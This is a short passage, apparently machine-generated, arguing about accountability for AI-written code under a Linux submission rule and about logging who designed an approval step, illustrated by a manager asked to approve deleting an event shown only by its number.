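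The Linux rule puts full responsibility on whoever submits the code. It doesn't have the same fault, because submitters choose what to submit, can test it first, and can usually hold it back if they don't understand it. "Full responsibility" is fair if it means that submitters can't blame the AI for code they chose to send, without excusing a company that sells a faulty coding tool.

A log should record who designed an approval step as well as who gave the approval. If a firm asks a manager why she allowed the deletion of event 4471, and the request showed her only that number, she is entitled to ask who decided that was enough information.
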